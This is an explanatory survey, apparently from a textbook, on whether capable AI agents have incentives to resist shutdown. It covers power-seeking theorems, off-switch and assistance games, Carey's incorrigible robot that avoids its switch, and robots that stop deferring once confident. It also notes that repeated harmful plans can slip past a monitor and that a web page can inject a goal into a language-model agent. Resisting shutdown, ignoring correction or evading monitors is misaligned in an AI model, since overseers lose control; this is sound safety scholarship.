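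To see why shutdown is usually a poor choice, suppose an agent can end up permanently off, in room A or in room B, and cares only about its average reward over unlimited time. Any three different rewards, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, can be assigned to these states in six ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent should avoid shutdown in the other four. With 1,000 states besides "off", it should avoid shutdown in 1,000 of every 1,001 assignments. Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of lasting outcomes that a dead one can't, so avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unlike the game's real score.

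"Most" here refers to a count of all the ways of rearranging any given reward function's rewards among the states, with each rearrangement treated equally. Designers don't choose rewards at random, though, and may deliberately pick one of the exceptions, so the count doesn't give the probability that a real system will resist shutdown.

The other assumptions matter too:

- The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments whose state the agent can see. Real tasks are usually only partly observable, and learned policies are rarely optimal.
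- The shutdown result is for agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time. The results for every discount factor require symmetries that few environments have.
- More power isn't always better. In one example, a route leads to three final states, while another leads more directly to two of them. The first gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is optimal with probability 2/3.
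- Nothing in the theorems shows when an agent that gains power takes it away from people.

Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent machines would seek power. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the results to many non-optimal decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a setting. In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that training a system with a reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue that reward. The theorems therefore support the third premise for patient and capable optimizers, but they can't show that training produces such optimizers.

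### Do capable systems need coherent preferences?

The first premise assumes coherent preferences, and the usual defence of that assumption is the money pump, a relative of the Dutch book. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she will pay a dollar for each move to a city she prefers, three moves will bring her back to where she started, three dollars poorer. He argued that competitors have a reason to exploit such preferences, and that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove them before anyone could exploit them and, in the limit, would behave like the rational agent of economics.

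The argument gives a reason to remove some inconsistencies, but researchers dispute how much it implies about behaviour. Rohin Shah pointed out in *Coherence Arguments Do Not Imply Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018) that any behaviour can be described as maximizing some utility function. Even the traveller is coherent if she enjoys going round in circles. Similarly, a robot that only twitches is maximizing utility if we give a utility of 1 to histories in which it twitches at every step and 0 to all others. This robot is coherent, but it has no reason to acquire resources or to protect itself from anything except an interruption to its twitching.

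Defenders reply that such a utility function only restates the behaviour and predicts nothing new. They mean preferences about outcomes, such as how much money a company makes, and a system that wastes resources will do worse by those preferences. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the system has preferences about outcomes, which the theorem doesn't show. Shah accepted that people may build goal-directed systems because they are useful. The case for expecting such systems then depends on what people want from AI and what training produces.

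The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed a different step. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), he denied that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid choosing an option worse than another it could have had. He objected mainly to the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to be able to compare any two options.

Suppose someone can't rank a holiday in the mountains against one by the sea, and adding $50 to the mountain holiday doesn't change that. Her preferences are incomplete, because if she were exactly indifferent, the extra $50 would make her prefer the mountains. She might swap "mountains plus $50" for the sea, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swap the sea for the mountains without the $50, which leaves her with the same holiday she started with and $50 less.

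Thornley's solution is a rule against choosing any option worse than one already turned down. Having given up "mountains plus $50", she refuses the second swap and loses nothing. She has to remember her past choices but not rank every pair of options. This matters for safety because an agent with no preference about when it shuts down might have no reason to give anything up for more time, unlike the chess robot, which ranks 605 wins above 6.

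John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences still waste opportunities. Imagine an agent that values scenery and comfort but has no rate of exchange between them, so it accepts a change only if neither gets worse. It will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One adds 10 to scenery and takes 1 from comfort, and the other does the reverse. The agent would refuse either offer and gain nothing, but if it decided in advance to accept whichever came, it could expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 on each measure.

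An agent that plans ahead would therefore adopt the second policy. If the agent can randomize among policies, any policy that wastes no such opportunity maximizes some weighted sum of scenery and comfort, so from outside the agent looks like a utility maximizer. But the weights are not fixed beforehand, and the reply depends on the agent planning over all the offers at once. Sami Petersen argued later in 2023 that agents can avoid exploitation without gradually filling in their missing preferences.

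This exchange supports only a weaker version of Omohundro's conclusion. Competition and planning push systems away from certain damaging mistakes, but a system can avoid those mistakes without having a complete ranking of outcomes.

### Will advanced AI consist of agents?

The first premise also assumes that people will build agents in a stronger sense than Russell and Norvig's definition, which includes even thermostats. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned this assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected very capable AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task with limited time and resources. Some would translate or design, and others would help develop new services.

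In drug discovery, for example, one service could search the literature, a second propose molecules, a third predict side effects and a fourth plan the trials. Together they might do better than any human team, although none would have a goal beyond its own task. Researchers could automate the improvement of AI in the same way, without building a machine that improves itself. Drexler argued that superhuman results don't require a unified agent with long-term goals. He didn't deny that such agents were possible or that people would build some, but he argued that safe services could help people deal with dangerous ones.

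Gwern Branwen had already given reasons for doubt in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He was answering Holden Karnofsky's 2012 proposal for "tool AI", which displays its recommendations and leaves the action to people, as a map program suggests a route. Branwen's first reason was that competition will tend to favor companies that let programs act without human approval. If a chemist has to approve each experiment, a drug company may test ten molecules a day, while a rival whose program runs the laboratory directly may test a thousand.

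His second reason was that acting makes a system more capable. A program that chooses its own experiments learns more from each piece of data than a program given a fixed set. A program also gets more from its computation by choosing which calculations to run, the problem Russell and Wefald studied in game programs. So even someone who only wants a good tool may do best by training an agent.

Branwen's case is strong where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker in work such as surgery or law, where a customer may pay extra for human approval. The two accounts also overlap. A program that runs a laboratory for a week is an agent by any definition in this dispute, but Drexler could still count it as a service if it has a fixed budget and its objective ends with the week's experiments. The argument about shutdown assumes both that programs will act for themselves, as Branwen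 claims, and that some of them will have goals that next week's resources could help them achieve.

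## What can replace a fixed objective?

A machine with a fixed, long-term objective has a reason to resist anyone who tries to turn it off or correct it. Stuart Russell, whose textbook had taught a generation of students about rational agents, concluded that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposed machines that still maximize expected utility, but according to human preferences, which the machines have to learn. Other researchers have proposed targeting something other than preferences, or building systems that don't pursue goals.

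### The standard model

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the usual approach to AI the standard model, in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". For example, a route planner minimizes travel time, and a reinforcement learner maximizes reward. Control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way.

Russell thinks the mistake was to apply a reasonable definition of human intelligence to machines. It makes sense for people to pursue their own objectives, but not to build machines that pursue fixed objectives which may well differ from theirs. The rules of a game define winning, but in medicine the right objective depends on what patients, families, hospitals and taxpayers want, and nobody knows all of this when a case begins.

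As with the hospital's scheduling program, an incomplete objective becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable. A capable program set to maximize clicks on a news site might choose articles that slowly make its readers' opinions more extreme, because readers with extreme opinions are easier to predict.

Russell's criticism of the standard model applies to common practice in AI, even though hardly anyone argued that designers should write down an objective and treat it as certainly correct. Russell and Norvig themselves warned in 1995 about the robot that earns points by bringing in dirt. But methods for search, planning and reinforcement learning nearly all take a goal, cost or reward as given, because that is a convenient way to set up a problem. The main exception is research on how robots and people work together, where the difficulty of writing down objectives was hard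 to ignore.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

If people can't write down what they want, a machine might infer it from what they do. Russell proposed this problem, now called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). An IRL program starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the person is maximizing, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent starts with rewards and learns how to behave. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) compares IRL to the economists' idea of revealed preferences, but for long sequences of decisions instead of single choices.

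Andrew Ng and Russell published three algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The main difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if every outcome has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal.

The earlier Markov decision process, about a machine that wears out, shows how little an observer may learn about a reward function from behaviour. The owner repairs the machine as soon as it is worn, at a cost of 5. An observer who knows everything except that cost can work out that immediate repair is optimal for any cost up to about 5.8. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour look as much better than the alternatives as possible. Here that means choosing the lowest cost the observer is willing to consider, which might be zero. The rule picks a single cost, but the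 owner's behaviour doesn't support that cost over any other up to about 5.8.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two further problems with using IRL to align a machine with people. A robot that observes someone every morning may correctly learn that she wants coffee, but it should then make coffee for her rather than want coffee itself. IRL also assumes that she acts as though nobody were watching and so makes coffee efficiently, which is a poor way to teach someone else to make it.

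Their solution is the assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It is a Markov game with two players, a human and a robot, and consists of:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a reward function with an unknown parameter θ, which stands for the human's preferences and which only the human can observe;
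- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor.

Both players receive the same reward, so the robot does well only if the human does. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches what the human does. Requests, commands and corrections also count as evidence.

In one example, a human makes two items, each of which can be a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers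 that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. She should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, although without the robot this would be her best choice only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned which parts of a map were valuable by watching a demonstration. An expert who cared only about her own reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The robot did significantly better across 500 randomly chosen reward functions when the demonstrations were chosen to teach it.

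Teaching can also distinguish between goals that efficient behaviour leaves ambiguous. Suppose coffee is available only in the kitchen, while tea is available both there and from a machine in the hall. A robot assigns equal probability to someone wanting coffee or tea, then sees them go to the kitchen. A coffee drinker would certainly go there and a tea drinker would go there half the time, so the probability of coffee rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that the robot's confidence has a ceiling of this kind, even when people behave perfectly rationally, whenever the best actions for one goal are a subset of the best actions for another. But if tea drinkers know that the robot is watching, they can always use the hall machine, so that the robot can infer that anyone who goes to the kitchen wants coffee.

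The best pair of policies for an assistance game is the solution to a partially observable Markov decision process in which θ is part of the hidden state. Solving this process is easier than solving a general game with private information, but still difficult. The calculation also assumes that the human and the robot have agreed on their policies in advance, but nobody can program the human to follow one. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger games solvable, including one in which a cook waits instead of picking up an ingredient that might mislead her robot about the recipe. It concluded that the method was still far from handling the real world.

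### The off-switch game

The simplest assistance game involves a single decision about an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot three choices. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans to do and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot calculates that its planned action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3:

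| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Defer to a person who errs at rate *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 7 − 10*e* |

The robot gains 3 by deferring to a person who judges correctly, because she stops the action exactly when it would do harm. This gain is the value of information, as with the doctor's test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

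The robot must also treat her decision as evidence about what she wants. If lightning might hit the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about the action from being switched off. Letting the action go ahead with probability *p*, whether it is good or bad, is worth only 4*p*, so the robot should protect itself from lightning. Uncertainty about the objective makes a difference only when the agent can still learn something. An agent that can never learn more about its reward can replace all the possibilities with their average, so it would treat the action as worth 4 and carry it out.

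If the person makes mistakes at a rate *e*, deferring is worth 7 − 10*e*. This is more than the 4 from acting only while *e* is below 0.3. The robot would be wrong 30% of the time if it acted, so in this example it should defer exactly when the person makes fewer mistakes than it does. At *e* = 0.1, deferring is worth 6. At *e* = 0.4 it is worth only 3, so the robot should act.

This is sometimes what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, since the car can drive correctly without help and the toddler can't judge its driving. But the robot has to estimate *e*, and a robot that underestimates people will ignore them when it shouldn't.

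People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In a more detailed version of the game, the human lets an action worth *U* go ahead with probability:

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and a larger β means more random decisions. When *U* is +10 or −10, the error rate is about 27% at a β of 10, so the robot defers, and about 30.3% at a β of 12, so it acts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that this formula and the bell-shaped beliefs used with it in the original paper are usually unrealistic. It gives a general solution for any pattern of beliefs and errors, in which five statistics determine what the robot does.

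A designer can't make a robot safe just by making it very uncertain. A robot that ignores what it knows about its customers will be easy to correct but not very useful, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. The robot in the game also has no other way to learn what the human wants. If it did, it might disable the switch, find out whether the action is good, and then decide whether to take it.

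In the basic game, the human also has all the information she needs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players who can't see everything. Suppose a self-driving taxi receives a message that a bridge is closed and turns onto a longer route. A passenger who hasn't seen the message might sensibly order it to stop. The taxi then has a reason not to defer, even though both are rational and want the same thing. If the taxi can show her the message, she no longer has that reason to stop it.

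### When the robot's model is wrong

The robot's reasons to defer depend on its model of what people might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programmer made a mistake in that model.

In his example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers it whatever it learns about θ. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human receives −50. Even if she received the maximum of 2 in every other case, her average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

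An off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it. The faulty robot treats the human's order as evidence about θ, but concludes that it should carry on whichever of the two values θ has. Carey then considers a robot that must obey a shutdown order. The human can ask this robot for the safe action and order a shutdown if it does the risky one instead. She gets 1 from the nine robots in ten that work and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9.

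But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the switch works, it will. Carey tries rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes the working robots shut themselves down too. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise expect makes it indifferent to shutting down, and then any small advantage, such as reusing the switch's parts, is enough to make it avoid the switch.

Another proposal was for the robot to obey every order during a trial period and check whether its model predicts the orders correctly. If the model doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. Carey shows that this fails if the robot can't tell two actions apart. If it records "shut down" and "carry on" as the same action, it will predict every order perfectly and later do the wrong one.

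One reply to Carey is that the robot should consider more possibilities, including errors in its own reward function. He answers that no machine can reason about every possible error, and that engineers will have to use approximations that may also contain errors. He wants the robot to have a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the program is faulty, and a slight incentive to keep that module. He thinks this design could probably be described as an assistance game, so his cases don't refute the approach, but they show that uncertainty about preferences can't replace a reliable off switch.

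### Does deference end?

Even a robot with a good model may stop deferring once it has learned enough. *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a discussion on LessWrong, notes that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is still something to learn. Yudkowsky's institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference and raised it in criticism of Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

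In the off-switch game, suppose the robot becomes 99% sure that its action is good. Acting is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. If the person makes a mistake 5% of the time, deferring is worth 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.4, so the robot ignores her.

Defenders of assistance games reply that this is correct if the robot's 99% confidence is justified, because the robot then makes fewer mistakes than the person and is acting for her benefit. They think critics are asking for something impossible, a rational agent that keeps accepting corrections it knows are mistaken. People's behaviour may also never settle some questions about what they want, in which case the robot would still have a reason to ask.

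The reply fails if the robot's confidence is not justified. Suppose the action is really good only 70% of the time, as in the first example. Acting is then worth 4, and deferring to the same person is worth 6.5. But the robot still calculates 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it ignores her when she could have prevented a mistake. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine has a reason to ask about the colour, but no answer will make it stop if its model leaves out the possibility that people don't want the paperclips.

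The main disagreement is therefore about how much we can trust the robot's model. Researchers who expect to get the model roughly right can accept that the robot will eventually stop deferring to humans. Those who don't expect this want the robot to accept correction even when it is confident, which assistance games don't guarantee.

### What if people don't act on their preferences?

A machine that learns from behaviour also needs to know how people make decisions. Russell points out that if someone loses a game of chess, a machine that assumes she is rational may conclude that she wanted to lose. To avoid this, it has to model the limits of human thought. It also has to recognise that people organise their actions into larger tasks. For example, someone writing an essay first decides to write the introduction, rather than comparing every possible sequence of words.

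A person's false beliefs cause similar mistakes. Owain Evans and a co-author describe IRL as inferring both the preferences and the beliefs behind someone's actions. If a man walks to a café that closed last week, he probably wants coffee and doesn't know it has closed. A machine that assumes he knows might conclude that he wants to visit a closed café.

More data won't necessarily solve this. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and ways of deciding. The chess player may want to win but choose moves badly, or want to lose and choose them well. Both explanations predict the same moves, and the simpler one isn't reliably correct. The machine needs further assumptions, for example that people usually want to win the games they choose to play.

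People understand each other with such assumptions, so a machine could start from them too. It can also ask the chess player whether she wanted to win, although her answer is also behaviour it has to interpret. Russell treats human irrationality as an open research problem, not as a reason to return to fixed objectives. He is right that a designer who writes down an objective also has to guess what people want, and a machine that treats that guess as certain can't correct it.

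Changing preferences make it harder to say what the machine should learn. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the preferences someone has in 2022, the ones she will have in 2035, or some average of the two. A machine might even change her preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as the news program does with its readers. He also asks how to weigh the preferences of different people, including those who want to harm others.

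### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that these difficulties come from treating preferences as the basis of alignment. They accept that machines should be uncertain about what people want but don't think a utility function can represent what people value.

One of their reasons is that some values have no common scale, so a person may be unable to rank two options, like the holidaymaker who couldn't rank the mountains against the sea. A machine that must give each option a number will assign her a preference she doesn't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people often form preferences from their values and reasons. If a man says he prefers the cheaper of two flats because he wants to save for his daughter's education, an assistant that records only his choice will have no basis for deciding what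 to do if she wins a scholarship.

They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that the people it affects should be able to agree on those norms. For example, a tax adviser should save her client money, but not by forging receipts, even if he wants her to. An AI tax adviser could follow the same rule without weighing the client's wish for forged receipts against everyone else's wish for honest tax returns.

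Russell can answer part of this, because by preferences he means how a person ranks whole futures, and that ranking can include concern for honesty or for other people. A machine that learned the ranking would also learn why the man wanted to save money. But if a person can't rank some futures, there is no complete ranking to learn, so the objection about missing preferences remains.

The people affected by role norms may not agree on them, and someone has to decide who takes part in setting them. Norms are also incomplete. A rule against forging receipts doesn't settle whether the adviser should mention a legal loophole that lawmakers plan to close. When norms conflict, the adviser still has to weigh one against another. But people can discuss norms and check afterwards whether an adviser followed them. A machine that follows norms still needs a good theory of its users' goals to be much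 help, so the proposal limits the role of preferences more than it replaces them.

### An AI that doesn't pursue goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues want to avoid giving a powerful machine any goals in the world. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions with probabilities. If several theories fit the data, the answer should reflect all of them, not just the most likely one.

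In decision theory's terms, a Scientist AI supplies the probabilities and leaves the utilities to people. A doctor could ask it how likely a patient is to recover with each treatment, and then choose a treatment with the patient. The system would have no reason to resist shutdown, because it isn't pursuing any outcome that shutdown would prevent.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI to speed up scientific research and to supervise AI agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate was too high. Someone still has to decide what counts as serious harm and how much risk to accept, since a 1% chance of deleting a file may be acceptable even though a 1% chance of killing someone is not. People therefore still have to specify human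 values, but the task is smaller and the choices are easier to inspect, and a mistake doesn't become the goal of a powerful agent.

Predictions can affect the world too. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for being right could learn to favour predictions of this kind. One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, and to train the system only on questions whose outcomes its answers can't influence.

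It is also easy to turn a good predictor into an agent. A company could ask the predictor which email is most likely to persuade a customer to sign a contract, send that email automatically, and then ask what to send next. The whole system then has a goal, even though the predictor has none. Branwen's argument that competition favours agents applies here too. A Scientist AI that is safe in itself may not prevent people from building dangerous agents, which is why its use as a supervisor matters so much.

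A supervisor has to be reliable against an agent that keeps trying. If the supervisor approves 1% of harmful plans and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 100 different harmful plans will get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The operators could reduce this risk by shutting the agent down after its first blocked plan.

The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't include a trained Scientist AI to test. No computer can consider every theory that fits the data, so engineers would have to approximate the answers with neural networks. Bengio and colleagues expect these approximations to improve with more computing power. Their theory can't show without experiments whether such a network would remain a pure predictor, because that depends on training.

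## Does the rational-agent model fit today's language-model agents?

Bengio and colleagues wanted to keep machines that predict separate from machines that act. Developers have since combined the two on a large scale. A language-model agent is a large language model, which predicts text, running in a loop with tools and memory to carry out tasks. It meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. It is much harder to establish whether it has anything like beliefs and utilities, and whether these explain its behavior.

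### How a language-model agent is built

Engineers first train a neural network on an enormous collection of documents. The network receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word or fragment that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to make the actual continuation more probable. To generate text, a program picks a likely word or fragment from the trained network's output, adds it to the passage and repeats.

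Engineers then train the network further with reinforcement learning. People compare or rate its answers, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. Engineers can also reward results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests.

The last ingredient is ordinary software. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model. The harness is the code that assembles the model's input, reads its output and runs the tools. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges tax twice:

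1. The harness sends the model the request, some general instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model produces a few lines of reasoning and a request to open a file.
3. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the text.
4. The model produces an edit and a request to run the tests.
5. The harness does both and adds the results. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it.

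A language-model agent's loop is the 1995 textbook's skeleton program, with the model choosing the actions. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. Before each action, the agent generates some reasoning, on which the action depends.

Two things have changed since the 1990s. The robot in Kaelbling and colleagues' example stored a probability for each square it might be in, whereas a language-model agent mostly stores text, such as "the fault may be in the checkout file". Arunkumar and colleagues' definition includes states, observations, memory, tools and a policy, but no reward function.

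### The return of 1990s ideas

As these agents spread, researchers returned to older work on belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs and multi-agent systems. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, counted how often certain phrases appeared in computer science publications. Terms for the formal languages agents used to exchange messages peaked in 2003, at about 44 publications per 100,000. "Agentic AI" reached 273 per 100,000 in 2025 and 807 in the first five months of 2026. These figures reflect changes in vocabulary as much as changes in research. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, regard "agentic" as largely a new buzzword for an established field.

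The older systems needed people to agree on meanings in advance. KQML, a message language of the early 1990s, had message types such as "ask" and "tell", which a program could use only if its designers had followed the specification. A later project, the Semantic Web, relied on people to label the data on web pages so that programs could interpret it. Petrova and colleagues argue that the language model now does most of the interpretation. A shopping agent can read a price from an ordinary web page even if the shop hasn't labelled it. Developers still maintain formal standards, however. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares nine of them, two of which let agents negotiate a message format while running.

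Language models also save BDI programmers some work. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) explains that in most BDI systems, programmers write the plans beforehand and the agent selects among them. A language model can write a new plan for a case nobody foresaw, and turn a vague request into specific goals. Bădică and colleagues describe hybrids that keep the BDI structure. In one, NatBDI, beliefs and plans are English sentences. The program picks a plan if the agent's beliefs imply the conditions for using it, and uses a learned policy if no plan fits.

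Language-model agents, however, are less reliable than traditional ones. When an engineer adds a fact to a traditional knowledge base, it stays there. If a user tells a language-model agent that the office has moved, the information lasts only as long as it remains in the text, unless the harness saves it. A BDI program stores each intention separately, with rules for dropping it, while a language-model agent's plan may be only a paragraph in its memory. Endless loops, which Arunkumar and colleagues list among the common failures, are a problem of deciding when to reconsider a plan.

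Percepts cause a newer problem. In a BDI agent, a percept changes the agent's beliefs. But a language-model agent receives its instructions and percepts as the same kind of text, so a web page containing "forward the user's files to this address" can change the agent's goals. Partly because of such problems, developers increasingly write the permitted sequence of steps into the harness and leave only local decisions to the model.

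Agiollo and Omicini worry that many developers now ignore beliefs, desires and intentions because the language model performs well without them. They think this makes complicated systems harder to engineer. Some specialists also doubt that groups of language-model agents are multi-agent systems in the older sense. Bădică and colleagues report these specialists' complaint that developers train the models individually to answer users, not to deal with other agents. Sander and colleagues define a multi-agent system as agents that work towards a common goal. This definition relies on the benevolent agent assumption, which Rosenschein and Genesereth dropped in 1985.

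### Where could a utility function be?

An engineer can print out the goals of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. But nobody writes a utility function for a language-model agent, so if it has one, it must come from the training reward, the prompt or tendencies the network has learned.

The reward is the most obvious candidate, but training doesn't simply maximize it. A common method also penalises the network for moving too far from its original predictions. The best policy under that method gives each answer the probability:

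new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the original network gives a careless answer with probability 90% and a careful one with probability 10%, and the rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. The probability of the careful answer rises to only 23% at β = 1, but to 94% at β = 0.2. The trained network is therefore a compromise between predicting text and maximizing reward. The agent also usually receives no reward once people are using it, and Turner's argument that training with a reward need not produce a system that pursues that reward applies here too.

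A language-model agent's prompt contains a goal, such as "fix the tax calculation without changing the checkout page". Like the goals of a 1990s planner, this goal doesn't specify how much computing time the repair is worth or whether a partial repair is better than none.

The remaining possibility is that a model's utilities lie in its learned tendencies. If the model makes the same trade-offs under many different prompts, we can treat those trade-offs as its utilities, wherever they came from. Most of the experiments test this possibility.

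### The simulator view

Some researchers think a language model simulates characters, and that it is a mistake to look for the model's own goals. If a character in a story finds a wallet, the network will probably have a miser keep it and a saint return it. The weights are the same in both cases, so neither choice reveals what the network prefers. These researchers see the helpful assistant as another character, which further training and the harness's instructions have made much more likely than the others.

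If this is right, the rational-agent model may describe the character a network simulates but not the network itself. This isn't necessarily reassuring, since a simulated thief with access to a bank account can still move real money. When the role changes, though, a simulator's apparent goals should change with the character, while a system with its own goals should keep pursuing them in any role that allows it.

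*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested whether models copy human preferences by inventing two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and telling models that people treat them differently. In one version, the only evidence of this was that people preferred 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits, which doesn't show which currency they like, because 28 is more than 26. As its title indicates, the paper attributes models' decision biases to imitating people without understanding them. It used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which are well behind the strongest models of 2026.

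The simulator view also fits heavily trained systems less well. If reinforcement learning produces the same tendencies in nearly every role, it makes little practical difference whether we attribute them to the network or to a character it almost always plays.

### Do their choices fit a utility function?

The rational-agent model could describe the choices a system has made, predict what the system will do in new kinds of situations, or describe the calculation inside the network. Evidence that it does one of these is not automatically evidence that it does the others.

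The best-known study of language models' choices is *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models, 18 of them open and five proprietary, which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers, using the formula:

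P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4 and both have a σ of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 80% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. The researchers checked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the rate was below 1% for the largest models. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

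Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference if asked directly. The researchers estimated this ratio by fitting curves to many choices, so it depends on the curves as well as the answers.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a stricter test. If a model has one ranking but answers noisily, its answers can be only so inconsistent. For example, if it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models to compare pairs of jokes, victims in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large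 for any single noisy ranking to explain, and controlling for wording and order didn't remove them.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several consistent rankings, any one of which may determine an answer. Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: A, B, C; then B, C, A; then C, A, B. It will pick A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. The overall pattern is a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. They call this view a "parliament of thoughts", and it resembles the simulator view, since a network trained on the writing of millions of people could reproduce many of their outlooks.

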